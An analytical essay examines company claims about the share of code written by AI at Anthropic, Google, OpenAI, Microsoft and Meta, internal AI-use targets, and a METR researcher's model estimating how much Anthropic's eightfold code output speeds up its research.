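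Brockman used the same numbers for two different measures, which is another reason to doubt that he was giving a count. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that during December coding agents went from writing "20% of your code to writing 80% of your code". He seems to have been speaking of developers in general. Earlier in April, on a podcast, he had used the same two numbers for the share of typical engineering tasks that models could do. The two shares are unlikely to have made the same jump in the same month, so the numbers are probably a rough description of how much the tools had improved. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count to support them.

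On April 29, 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on stage with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that AI had written "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories, where it stores its code (Crouse, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*). He very likely meant new code. To have written that share of all Microsoft's code, some of it decades old, AI would have had to add between 25 and 43 percent as much code as people had written in the company's whole history, mostly since GitHub Copilot came out in 2022. It's also unclear whether he was describing the whole company or a selection of its work, because PC Gamer has him limiting the claim to "some of our projects", whereas other outlets heard "and some of our projects". PC Gamer called the number "fuzzy at best", partly because it could include autocompletion.

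About three weeks later, Semafor reported that Nadella had said AI wrote as much as a third of Microsoft's software. This May 2025 figure seems to be the latest share the company has given. Since then, Microsoft has mostly published usage figures. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that over 90 percent of its developers use GitHub Copilot and that automated AI review covers 90 percent of its pull requests, speeding up their completion by more than 10 percent. In the prepared remarks for its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) gave no share for its own code. Nadella did say that one in three pull requests on GitHub involves an agent, but GitHub has 225 million users, so this figure describes much of the world's software, not Microsoft's in particular.

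Meta has published even less. Zuckerberg gave no number when Nadella asked him for one in April 2025, but he bet that AI would do "maybe half the development" within a year, The Express Tribune reported. In 2026 he told investors that AI was speeding up software development at Meta, but the company has not disclosed how much development time AI has saved, according to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*. The most detailed numbers from Meta are goals it set for its own engineers.

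### When the share becomes a target

Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes internal Meta documents that Business Insider obtained. In Meta's creation organization, which is responsible for core platforms such as Facebook and WhatsApp, the goal for the first half of 2026 was for 65 percent of engineers to write more than 75 percent of their committed code using AI. The Scalable Machine Learning organization aimed for 50 to 80 percent "AI-assisted" code by February 2026. Across the central product organizations, the goals were for 55 percent of software engineers' code changes to be "Agent-Assisted" and for 80 percent of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools.

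The first of these goals is about engineers, the second about code, the third about changes and the last about people who have adopted a tool. Headlines shortened the first goal to 75 percent, as in People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*, but an organization could meet it with AI helping to write a much lower share of its code. If 65 percent of engineers reach just over 75 percent, the others use no AI, and everyone commits the same amount of code, AI has helped to write about 49 percent of the total.

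When nobody sets a goal, an engineer uses AI mainly when it's easier than writing the code by hand, so a rising share of AI-written code is some evidence that the tools have become more useful. Once a manager asks for 75 percent, the engineer has a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

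An engineer can raise AI's share of the code without getting more done. If AI wrote 60 of the 100 lines in a change, the engineer can ask it for 60 lines of tests that the change doesn't need, which raises AI's share to 75 percent, as the goal requires. Making a change "Agent-Assisted" is even easier if asking an agent to rename one variable is enough. Engineers can also choose work that suits the tools, such as long repetitive edits, and put off a subtle bug whose fix is three lines long. An honest engineer who wants to do what the company asks might do all of this.

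There are signs that staff feel this kind of pressure. People Matters reports that Meta includes "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews from 2026, and that the targets came while the company was cutting staff. A memo published by 404 Media urged people working on Meta's virtual-reality products to go "5X faster" with AI. At Microsoft, Nadella told employees to stop wasting tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, which determine how much the models cost to run. *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that he admitted to "tokenmaxxing" himself, or using as many tokens as possible, and called it addictive. This is an example of heavy AI use becoming an end in itself at a large software company, though it doesn't prove that engineers at Meta padded their code.

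Companies may still have good reasons for setting such goals. Learning to work with agents takes time, and engineers under deadline pressure may never do it unless somebody insists. The share of AI-written code can help track whether they are learning. But when it is a goal, it partly measures how well staff follow instructions, so it isn't independent evidence that the tools help. Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer whom The Next Web cites, argues more broadly that companies typically produce their internal AI productivity numbers to hit adoption targets, and that nobody outside can audit them.

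Meta may not measure all of its own targets. A senior engineering manager wrote of the Scalable Machine Learning goal, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Without a count, someone has to estimate whether the team has reached 50 percent, and knowing the target could bias the estimate.

Anthropic says that its staff produce more code because they use AI and that it doesn't reward them for the number of lines they write, which removes the most obvious reason to pad code. But as Greenblatt suggested, staff might use Claude more than they otherwise would in order to test it, which could inflate the 80 percent figure too.

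The latest figures, with the two competing estimates for Anthropic in October 2025, are as follows.

| Company | Date | Figure | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | 90 percent (Amodei) | Code on "many teams"; he didn't specify which code |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50 percent (Greenblatt) | Merged lines across the company, as estimated by an outsider |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Lines merged into production and attributed to Claude |
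| Google | April 2026 | 75 percent | New code that AI generated and engineers approved; formula unpublished |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | About 80 percent | Unclear; perhaps AI involvement in coding, or developers' code in general |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | Up to a third | Software "written by AI", in an interview; method unpublished |
| Microsoft | June 2026 | Over 90 percent | Developers who use GitHub Copilot, not code |
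| Meta | First half of 2026 | 65 percent of engineers above 75 percent | A goal for committed code written using AI, in one organization |

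## Code merged per engineer and what it says about research output

Code output at least measures an amount, whereas Anthropic's 80 percent share doesn't show whether its engineers get more done than they used to. Anthropic seems to be the only one of the five companies to publish its code output year by year.

Code merged per engineer at Anthropic hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic reports that it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy, and rose faster in 2026, when newer models could work alone for longer. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The last figure probably covers only about half the quarter. Kwa calculates that, if the trend continued, output was more than 10 times the 2021–2024 level by the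 end of June.

### What the eightfold figure compares

Near the top of its post, Anthropic says engineers "on average" ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Further down, it says the "typical engineer" merges 8 times as much per day as in 2024. The difference in baseline matters little, because if output in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the earlier level, including that year would raise the baseline by only 12 percent.

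The difference between an average and a typical engineer could matter a lot more. Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024. Now eight of them merge 300 lines each, and two who run many agents at once merge 2,800 each. The average has risen eightfold, to 800 lines, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled. Kwa takes the 8 to be total code divided by the number of contributors, and warns that it doesn't describe the median contributor.

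The eightfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 80 percent share. Engineers now merge 8 lines for every line they merged in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of the code, it wrote 6.4 of those 8 lines, which leaves up to 1.6 that it didn't write. Engineers would then be producing up to 60 percent more code without Claude than they produced in total before it could write much. That is implausible for people who mostly direct and review agents. If they still typed as much as they did in 2024, the share Claude didn't write would be 12.5 percent, and if they typed a quarter as much, it would be about 3 percent. Anthropic's footnote gives a more likely explanation, that the remainder includes missed attributions and automatically generated code. The split between Claude and everyone else is therefore a much rougher estimate than the total.

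Changes in staff may also explain part of the rise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, reports that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and that the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. If senior engineers merge more code than juniors, code merged per engineer would have risen somewhat even without better tools.

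To deal with this, the study follows the same engineers over time. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the method. The study counts an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and compares 192 adopters with 74 engineers who had not adopted agents. It controls for each person's usual output and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents. Changes in who works at Anthropic can't produce that result, but engineers' choice of when to adopt can, as with Google's Transform Code. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption wasn't random.

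The study also reports that commits per engineer (a commit is a saved set of changes) have risen to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, says the rise took six months. Lines per engineer rose only three- or fourfold between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The two counts may cover different staff or slightly different dates, or commits may have become smaller, since an agent can save its work after every step.

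### From code output to research output

Eight times as much code can't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tries to infer the serial labor acceleration from this increase in code. The note gives his own opinion, and he writes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did, though the main results are easy to reproduce by hand.

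Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing, talking to colleagues and watching experiments. He assumes that coding took half of the time before AI, that AI speeds up only coding, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. He also initially assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before AI.

The simplest case is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Researchers then go on spending half of their time on code however fast it gets, so eight times as much code means that coding itself is eight times faster. The other half of the work goes on as before. Research output rises by the code multiple *M* raised to the power β, the share of time that coding used to take:

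*U* = *M*^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

At any other elasticity, researchers change how much time they spend coding, so the code multiple and the coding speedup come apart. If coding is *g* times faster, then

*M* = *g* × (share of time spent coding now) / (share of time spent coding before).

When researchers divide their time in the best way, this simplifies to *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1). The serial labor acceleration *U* depends on *g* and σ through the formula that gave the gains from a tenfold coding speedup:

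*U* = [β · *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody has measured *g* or σ at Anthropic. But *M* is 8, so for each value of σ only one value of *g* fits.

If σ = 0.5, which makes code a poor substitute for thought, the equation for *M* becomes 8 = √(*g* · *U*), so *g* · *U* = 64. Solving this together with the formula for *U* gives a coding speedup of about 23 and a serial labor acceleration of about 2.75. Researchers would then spend only 17 percent of their time coding, because they would have more than enough code and need to think about what to do with it. As a check, coding 23.3 times as fast for 17.2 percent of the time instead of 50 percent produces 8 times as much code.

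At σ = 2, code is a good substitute for other work. *U* is (*g* + 1)/2 and *M* is *g*²/*U*, so coding is only about 4.8 times faster, but researchers spend 83 percent of their time on it. The serial labor acceleration is about 2.91. Kwa's results for a wider range of elasticities are as follows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup that fits | Time now spent coding | Serial labor acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
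| 0 | None | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

### Why the answer barely moves

The coding speedup in this table varies by a factor of 27, while the acceleration stays between 2.56 and 3.07. Researchers would have produced far more than eight times as much code if coding were very fast and extra code very valuable, and less if coding were only a little faster and extra code not worth much. So a large speedup has to go with extra code of low value, or a small speedup with extra code of high value, and either combination gives about the same gain in research.

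For this reason Kwa prefers code output to coding speedup as a starting point. If we knew only that coding had become eight times faster, the acceleration would be 2.2 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2, a much wider range. Code output already reflects how researchers reacted to the speedup, provided they reacted sensibly.

The elasticity also matters little here partly by luck. Kwa shows that it has almost no effect on the answer when the code multiple is close to 7.4 (*e*²), and the multiple here happens to be 8. The elasticity matters more at other multiples. If output rose to 20 times the old level, the same equations would give an acceleration of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. So the method will become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing as it has.

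An elasticity (σ) of 0 doesn't fit the data. Under Amdahl's law, even instant coding would at most double research output, which would need only twice as much code. Nobody would have a reason to write more, so the code multiple could never exceed 1 / (1 − β), which is 2. Kwa therefore rules out strict bottlenecks. He also argues that σ is at least 0.5, since he doesn't believe that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17 percent of their time on it.

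But that argument holds only if the extra code is useful. If researchers are writing code they don't need, they can exceed the cap at any elasticity.

### How much of the job was coding?

The estimated acceleration depends most on the assumed share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa sets this share at one half throughout and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. At σ = 1, eight times the code gives an acceleration of 4.8 if coding took three quarters of the job, 2 if it took a third, and 1.7 if it took a quarter.

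Some people would assume that coding took up a small share of working time before agents. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, ran an article in 2026 arguing that coding was never the bottleneck in making software. That article is about programming in general, and AI researchers may spend more or less time coding than other programmers do. Anthropic has not published a figure for the years before agents, so an eightfold rise in code could mean an acceleration of either less or more than 2x.

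### Longer code for the same result

The most obvious objection is that AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Kwa takes his estimate of this effect from METR's 2025 trial, in which open-source developers merged about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Only ten developers provided data for both conditions, and the true factor could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. Models have also changed a lot since the trial.

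If the factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the eightfold rise in merged code is a rise of about 4.4 times in what the code does. The square root of 4.4 is 2.1, so this correction alone lowers Kwa's acceleration from 2.83 to close to 2. If the factor is 2, the acceleration is exactly 2.

Kwa doubts that the factor is much larger than 2, because of when the increase happened. In the last quarter of 2025, output was only 2.5 times the old level, although he estimates that AI was already writing most of the code. Later models don't seem much more verbose than the ones Anthropic was using then, so most of the growth from 2.5 to 8 times must have another cause.

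This is a reasonable argument about the later growth, but it doesn't cover the first part of the rise. If long-windedness explained most of the increase to 2.5, the whole eightfold rise would still have to be divided by up to 2.5. Kwa also concedes that the problem could grow along with the speedup, since researchers who no longer have time to read code won't notice that it is bloated. Anthropic could settle much of this with data it already has, by having a model delete every unneeded line from samples of code by people and by Claude and comparing how much of each sample is left.

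### Code that hardly matters

AI can also write code that does something new but isn't worth much. METR calls this kind of work "Cadillac tasks". Kwa gives examples from METR's staff: a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project, a web page for following long agent runs, and a complete second version of a project's statistics, made for one sanity check. He thinks such code might be only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code.

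An elasticity below 1 explains some of this, because each additional piece of code is then worth much less than the one before it. Kwa adds that the value can't be arbitrarily low. Suppose an agent lets a researcher build a dashboard in one hour instead of 25, and the researcher does that rather than spend the hour writing important code by hand. The dashboard must then be worth at least as much as an hour of important code, so each of the 25 hours it would have taken by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth as much. This minimum is very low, and it holds only if the researcher chose sensibly.

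An example from Anthropic shows how hard these tasks are to value. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had left the errors alone for a long time and would never have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so the work was worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

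Kwa also finds it plausible that coding has become more fun and that people spend more time on it than is good for their research, which would make his method overestimate the acceleration. Suppose coding is 5.3 times faster and researchers spend three quarters of their time on it instead of half. They produce 5.3 × 1.5 = 8 times as much code, and the method gives an acceleration of 2.83 at σ = 1. But they do only half as much of everything else, so the true acceleration is the square root of 8 × 0.5, which is 2. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets faster, whereas the error from long-winded code is closer to a fixed proportion.

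### When AI helps most with the least important code

Agents are probably more helpful with a throwaway plotting script than with code for a very expensive training run. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes code that can't easily replace each other, and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code.

Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For total output to rise eightfold, AI has to make low-stakes code about 22.6 times faster to write and high-stakes code about 2.8 times faster. Researchers then move most of their coding time to high-stakes code, because it is now scarcer. They write about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code as before. The total value of the code rises by a factor of 6.2 instead of 8, and the acceleration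 is 2.5 instead of 2.83.

If low-stakes code took 30 to 90 percent of coding time before AI, the acceleration is between 2.33 and 2.66. If Claude's code is also 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the acceleration falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

In a more extreme version, AI would make writing a small amount of low-stakes code more than 20 times faster and help with nothing else. Kwa finds this implausible because Anthropic's staff now write very little code of any kind by hand, and they would be unlikely to have stopped writing the important parts themselves if AI didn't save them time on those too.

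### Whose code it is

Anthropic divides the total by its number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If salespeople started merging small changes, they would lower the average and hide part of the gain. If people who merged something twice a year stopped, the average would rise without anyone working faster. Kwa thinks a large effect of that kind is unlikely.

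A bigger problem is that many contributors work on products instead of research. Suppose half of the contributors build products and merge 14 times as much code as before, while the other half do research and merge twice as much. The average increase would be 8 times, but the researchers' acceleration would be only 1.4 at σ = 1. Kwa writes that if the gains were concentrated outside research, Anthropic's research acceleration would be lower than his estimate. Anthropic could publish the series for its research teams alone, which would be far more informative about AI progress than the company-wide one.

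### Where Kwa ends up

As an example of disagreement within METR, Kwa quotes Nate Rush's comment on a draft. Rush finds a twofold acceleration plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single number. In Rush's example, AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless, so eight times as much code is about 2.7 times as much real code. Rush says the argument then fails. The acceleration would be about 1.6 at σ = 1. Because 2.7 is far from 7.4, the elasticity matters again, and the estimate ranges from 1.5 at σ = 2 to 1.8 at σ = 0.5. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that it doesn't matter who counts as a contributor.

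The figure could also be higher, because Kwa's calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

The table below shows the effect of each assumption at σ = 1. The combinations in the last two rows are additional calculations using Kwa's formula.

| Assumption | Useful code compared with 2024 | Serial labor acceleration |
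|---|---|---|
| Every line counts fully | 8 times | 2.8 |
| Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be | 4.4 times | 2.1 |
| Rush's discounts for length and value | 2.7 times | 1.6 |
| Length factor of 1.83, and coding was a third of the job | 4.4 times | 1.6 |
| Length factor of 1.83, and other work is 1.3 times faster | 4.4 times | 2.4 |

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than 2 times as productive, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That estimate seems somewhat high for his own assumptions. An acceleration of 2.5 needs 6.25 times as much useful code, so all the discounts together can't exceed a factor of 1.28. And 2.5 is already the middle of his range for low-stakes and high-stakes code before any discount for length. Keeping it would require Claude's code to be hardly longer than a person's, or AI to help a good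 deal with other work, which "coding agents alone" excludes. A figure near 2 is easier to defend, though uncertainty about how much of the job used to be coding could put it anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Even if researchers were 3 times as productive, overall AI progress would speed up by less, because compute also limits it.

### Whether the extra code is good

All of these calculations would be too generous if Claude's code were full of mistakes. Anthropic says that many, but not all, of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. It also reports that engineers correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions that succeeded rose from about 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026.

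Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded by looking for clear signs that Claude did what the user wanted and didn't need correcting. If the engineer doesn't check the result closely, a session can look successful even when the result is wrong, and this becomes more likely as engineers get busier. So the rise is good evidence that engineers are more satisfied, but weaker evidence that the code is better.

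The October study uses a better test, comparing code that an agent wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same folder of the codebase. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* checks for several signs of trouble: engineers deleting the code within 90 days, deleting it as part of a bug fix, or undoing the change entirely; notes that the code needs more work; comments that switch off automatic style checks; and tests that sometimes fail for no clear reason. Engineers deleted and undid the agents' code no more often than code they wrote by hand.

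Comparing the same person's hand-written and agent-written code in the same place controls for many differences, such as some teams having messier code, but not for the engineer's choice of what to write by hand. If people keep the hardest parts for themselves, their own code should need more fixing, and an equal rate of fixes would then mean that the agents did worse on comparable work. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the result, because the company published only totals and charts.

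These tests also don't measure whether anybody needed the code or whether it is longer than it should be. The results are a good answer to the worry that Claude's code breaks things, but they give no reason to change Kwa's discounts for length and usefulness.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defends lines of code as a rough measure of productivity with agents, because human output used to have a hard limit. He says that 200 lines of working, debugged code was an incredibly good day for an engineer, and that most days produced 50 or 60. An eightfold increase from 55 lines would be 440 a day, more than twice what he considers an exceptional day, and an engineer who does that every day is clearly working in a new way. But the count doesn't show how much more useful work gets done. Developers made about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025, according to Anthropic's post, and by the middle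 of 2026 they were making 275 million a week. That is a pace of about 14 billion a year, but the world is almost certainly not getting 14 times as much useful software.

In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated the value of each task by comparing it with freelance job postings instead of counting lines. Market prices measure value better than line counts do, because a client wouldn't pay a freelancer more for writing the same function in 40 lines instead of 20. The method would work less well for research, where most tasks have no market price and a small experiment can be worth more than a large piece of software. Anthropic also found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. Better code could explain this, but people also began using Claude for more work that isn't programming, which alone would lower the share.

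### Review and attention

If every engineer merges eight times as much code and a colleague still has to read all of it, every engineer has eight times as much to review. Someone who spent four hours a week on reviews would need 32. Nobody has that much time, so engineers have to read faster, read less or let AI do some of the reading.

Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial help, since engineers had missed all of those bugs. The company doesn't report how often the reviewer would have raised false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

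Fiona Fung, who manages the team that makes Claude Code, said on a podcast in June 2026 that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the October study supports her. By August, agents at Anthropic worked 6 hours for every hour worked by the staff directing them, and 19 hours in the research organization. The study assumes a 40-hour week, so an average researcher had agents working about 760 hours a week, equivalent to an average of four or five agents running day and night.

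People can't keep up with the output. The study estimates that even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Twenty hours of reading at that speed is 300,000 words. Code usually takes longer to read than prose, and engineers' agents presumably write more.

In agent sessions that people direct, the agent spends about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the figure as 80 percent of the delays, which would be a weaker finding. But Hochstein (2026), who writes about software and complex systems, also reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, he points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping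 agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent uses almost no computing power, so the waiting itself may cost the company very little. It would be a real loss if people left valuable work undone because they couldn't get to it.

Changes in how staff spend their time are better evidence that using many agents creates extra work. The study sorts a sample of 2,000 short summaries of chats with Claude and finds that the share about "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent. Meta-work includes writing instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. Some of this work produces code that adds to the lines engineers merge but serves only to manage the production of other code. Part of the eightfold rise therefore comes from managing so many agents.

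Kwa suggests measuring how Anthropic's staff now divide their time, because this would narrow the range of plausible values for the elasticity. If they spend a smaller share of their time on code than before, σ is below 1, and further improvements in coding will help less. At σ = 0.5, where eight times the code means an acceleration of 2.75, the acceleration would rise only to 4 even if code took no time to write. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which suggests a smaller share of time on code. But the company also tripled in size over that year, and people in larger companies have more meetings with or without AI.

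## Anthropic's 2025 survey of how its staff use Claude

Counts of merged code don't measure how much of the extra code was needed, which the people doing the work are better placed to judge. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code. It published the results that December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the figures describe an early stage of working with agents.

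### Who answered and what Anthropic asked

Anthropic posted the survey in several internal Slack channels and got 68 answers. It also selected 20 research and product teams and directly messaged 207 people on them, and 64 answered. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Anthropic acknowledges that people who were especially engaged with Claude or had strong opinions about it were probably more likely to take part. It could have partly tested this by comparing the Slack volunteers with the people it messaged directly, but it published only combined results.

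The published form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions, starting with the respondent's name. After questions about experience, team and role, staff recalled how they had used AI 12 months earlier, described their current use and predicted their use 12 months ahead. They gave shares of work in bands of 20 percentage points. For productivity they chose from eight options, which ranged in steps of 20 points from "I get less done than before" to more than 100 percent more done "in the same time".

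Anthropic reports averages without explaining how it calculated them from the bands respondents chose. If it used the middle of each band, an average share of work could be wrong by up to ten points in either direction. The top productivity band, which 14 percent of respondents chose, has no upper limit. Counting their gain as 200 percent instead of 110 percent would raise the average gain by almost 13 points, for example from 50 percent to 63 percent.

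The recalled figures are even weaker evidence. Claude Code did not exist in August 2024, so staff had to remember how much a chatbot had helped them a year before, and people impressed by a new tool may remember the old one as worse than it seemed at the time. Anyone who had joined Anthropic during the year was presumably describing a previous job. Anthropic asked staff when they had joined but published no results by joining date.

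### What staff reported

| Average answer | August 2024, recalled | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving Claude or other AI tools | 28 percent | 59 percent |
| Gain in productivity from AI | 20 percent | 50 percent |

Anthropic describes the rise in the reported productivity gain, from 20 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, as a two- to threefold increase. The gain did grow that much, but total output rose much less. By those figures, someone who would get 100 units of work done without AI got 120 done in 2024 and 150 in 2025, an increase of 25 percent.

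The two rows also suggest that most of the improvement came from using Claude on more of the work, and that it sped up the assisted work only slightly more than before. If people used Claude in 59 percent of their working time and got 1.5 times as much done overall, they got about 1.85 times as much done in the assisted hours (0.41 + 0.59 × 1.85 = 1.5). The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.7 times. The calculation is rough, since work that "involves" Claude could include a single question to a chatbot. But such a small increase is surprising for a year in which staff moved from a chatbot to an agent. They may have extended Claude to work where it helped less, or overestimated how much the chatbot had helped in 2024.

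Anthropic says the 50 percent gain roughly matches its own records, in which merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67 percent as the engineering organization adopted Claude Code. But staff were comparing their work with having no AI at all, whereas engineers who adopted Claude Code could already use the chatbot. The 67 percent rise is therefore more comparable to the 25 percent rise over the year, which is much smaller. The difference may be because pull requests became smaller or less important, or because engineers gained more than the survey's mix of engineers and researchers. In *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, which advertises a dashboard for customers who want to make the same count, Anthropic calls pull requests an "incomplete measure" of how fast developers work.

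Debugging was the most common use, and 55 percent of respondents used Claude for it every day. Daily use was 42 percent for understanding existing code and 37 percent for writing new features. A respondent could be in all three groups. High-level design and planning was among the less frequent uses.

More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work to Claude. Anthropic notes that some people may have counted only work that needs no checking, while others included work that needs a light check. Either way, people were supervising Claude through most of the work they used it for. In the interviews, staff said they handed over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, boring, or so unimportant that code quality hardly mattered. They kept for themselves design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organization. One person wouldn't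 use Claude for a task of under ten minutes, and explaining a team's codebase to it could take longer than doing the task. These habits fit Kwa's assumption that AI speeds up low-stakes code the most.

Anthropic asked whether each person's role was mainly research or engineering, but it did not publish a separate productivity figure for researchers.

### Time saved and output gained

Anthropic also asked staff how Claude affected the time they spent on 11 kinds of task, such as debugging, testing and documentation. They answered on a five-point scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase". In a separate question, they used the same scale to rate its effect on their output volume. In almost every category, staff reported a modest net fall in time spent and a larger net rise in output.

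Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a week debugging and fixed eight bugs. With Claude she spends three hours and fixes twelve, so her debugging time falls by 25 percent, her output rises by 50 percent, and she fixes four bugs an hour instead of two. At the same speed, she could have fixed only eight bugs and finished in two hours, which would have given her two free hours instead of one free hour and four extra fixes. How much she gains depends on whether the extra fixes matter and on what she does with the free time. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its staff spent the time they saved on more engineering, on checking Claude's work, or on something outside work.

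The wording of the form makes the answers harder to interpret. Anthropic takes them to cover whole categories of work, so that someone can spend less time on debugging overall while fixing more bugs. But the form's phrase "time spent on the task" could also mean the time taken to fix one bug. Some people may also have rated their hourly output, because Anthropic's examples of output volume included plots made "per unit of time". Their answers about time and output would then partly measure the same thing. Anthropic's note beside the time question also equated spending less time with being more productive, so someone who spent longer on testing because Claude had made thorough tests worthwhile would have had to give an answer that implied lower productivity.

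Although time spent on tasks fell on average, some people reported spending significantly more time on tasks with Claude. Most of them said they had to debug and clean up its code, or work to understand code they hadn't written. One said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have given up on immediately. The extra cleanup is a drawback, but persisting with such tasks may be worth the extra time.

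None of the three questions was about value. The overall productivity question was about getting more done in the same time. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys report the time saved on their current mix of tasks, which overstates the gain in value. In METR's own survey, the median reported gain in value was 1.3 times for March 2025, estimated in retrospect, and 2 times for March 2026. Anthropic's figure of 1.5 times for August 2025 is therefore in line with what people elsewhere believe, although developers in METR's 2025 trial greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

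### The 27 percent that nobody would have done

Anthropic asked staff what share of their work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that no one would have done it. The average answer was 27 percent. Staff mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, tests, larger versions of existing projects, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. They also mentioned fixing "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly structured code.

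Combining the averages gives an estimate of the effect on value. If someone produces 150 units of work instead of 100, and 59 percent of it involves Claude, then Claude is involved in 88.5 units. Of those, 27 percent, or about 24 units, would not otherwise exist. Somebody would have done the other 126 units eventually. The gain in value depends on how much the 24 extra units are worth.

| Value of an extra unit, compared with an ordinary one | Total value | Gain over 100 |
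|---|---|---|
| The same | 150 | 50 percent |
| Half | 138 | 38 percent |
| A tenth | 128.5 | About 28 percent |
| Nothing | 126 | 26 percent |

This assumes that staff were thinking of shares of output. If they meant shares of working time, about 29 of the 150 units are extra, because assisted hours produce more. The gain would then be 21 percent if the extra units were worthless. Even so, staff would have gained a good deal from Claude if their other estimates were right.

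The share of work that staff would not have done without AI may have grown as agents improved. METR (2026) looked at eight pull requests by one of its own staff, apparently from January 2026, and found that 3.5 of them were this kind of extra work. All the extra work together made up about 47 percent of the time the eight would have taken by hand.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on an anonymous 2026 survey of technical staff at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Asked about the value of their work with coding agents, staff named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value" in 59 percent of answers. Of 44 descriptions of work done only because staff had an agent, 36 percent involved unfamiliar code or technology, and 25 percent were tasks they would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else.

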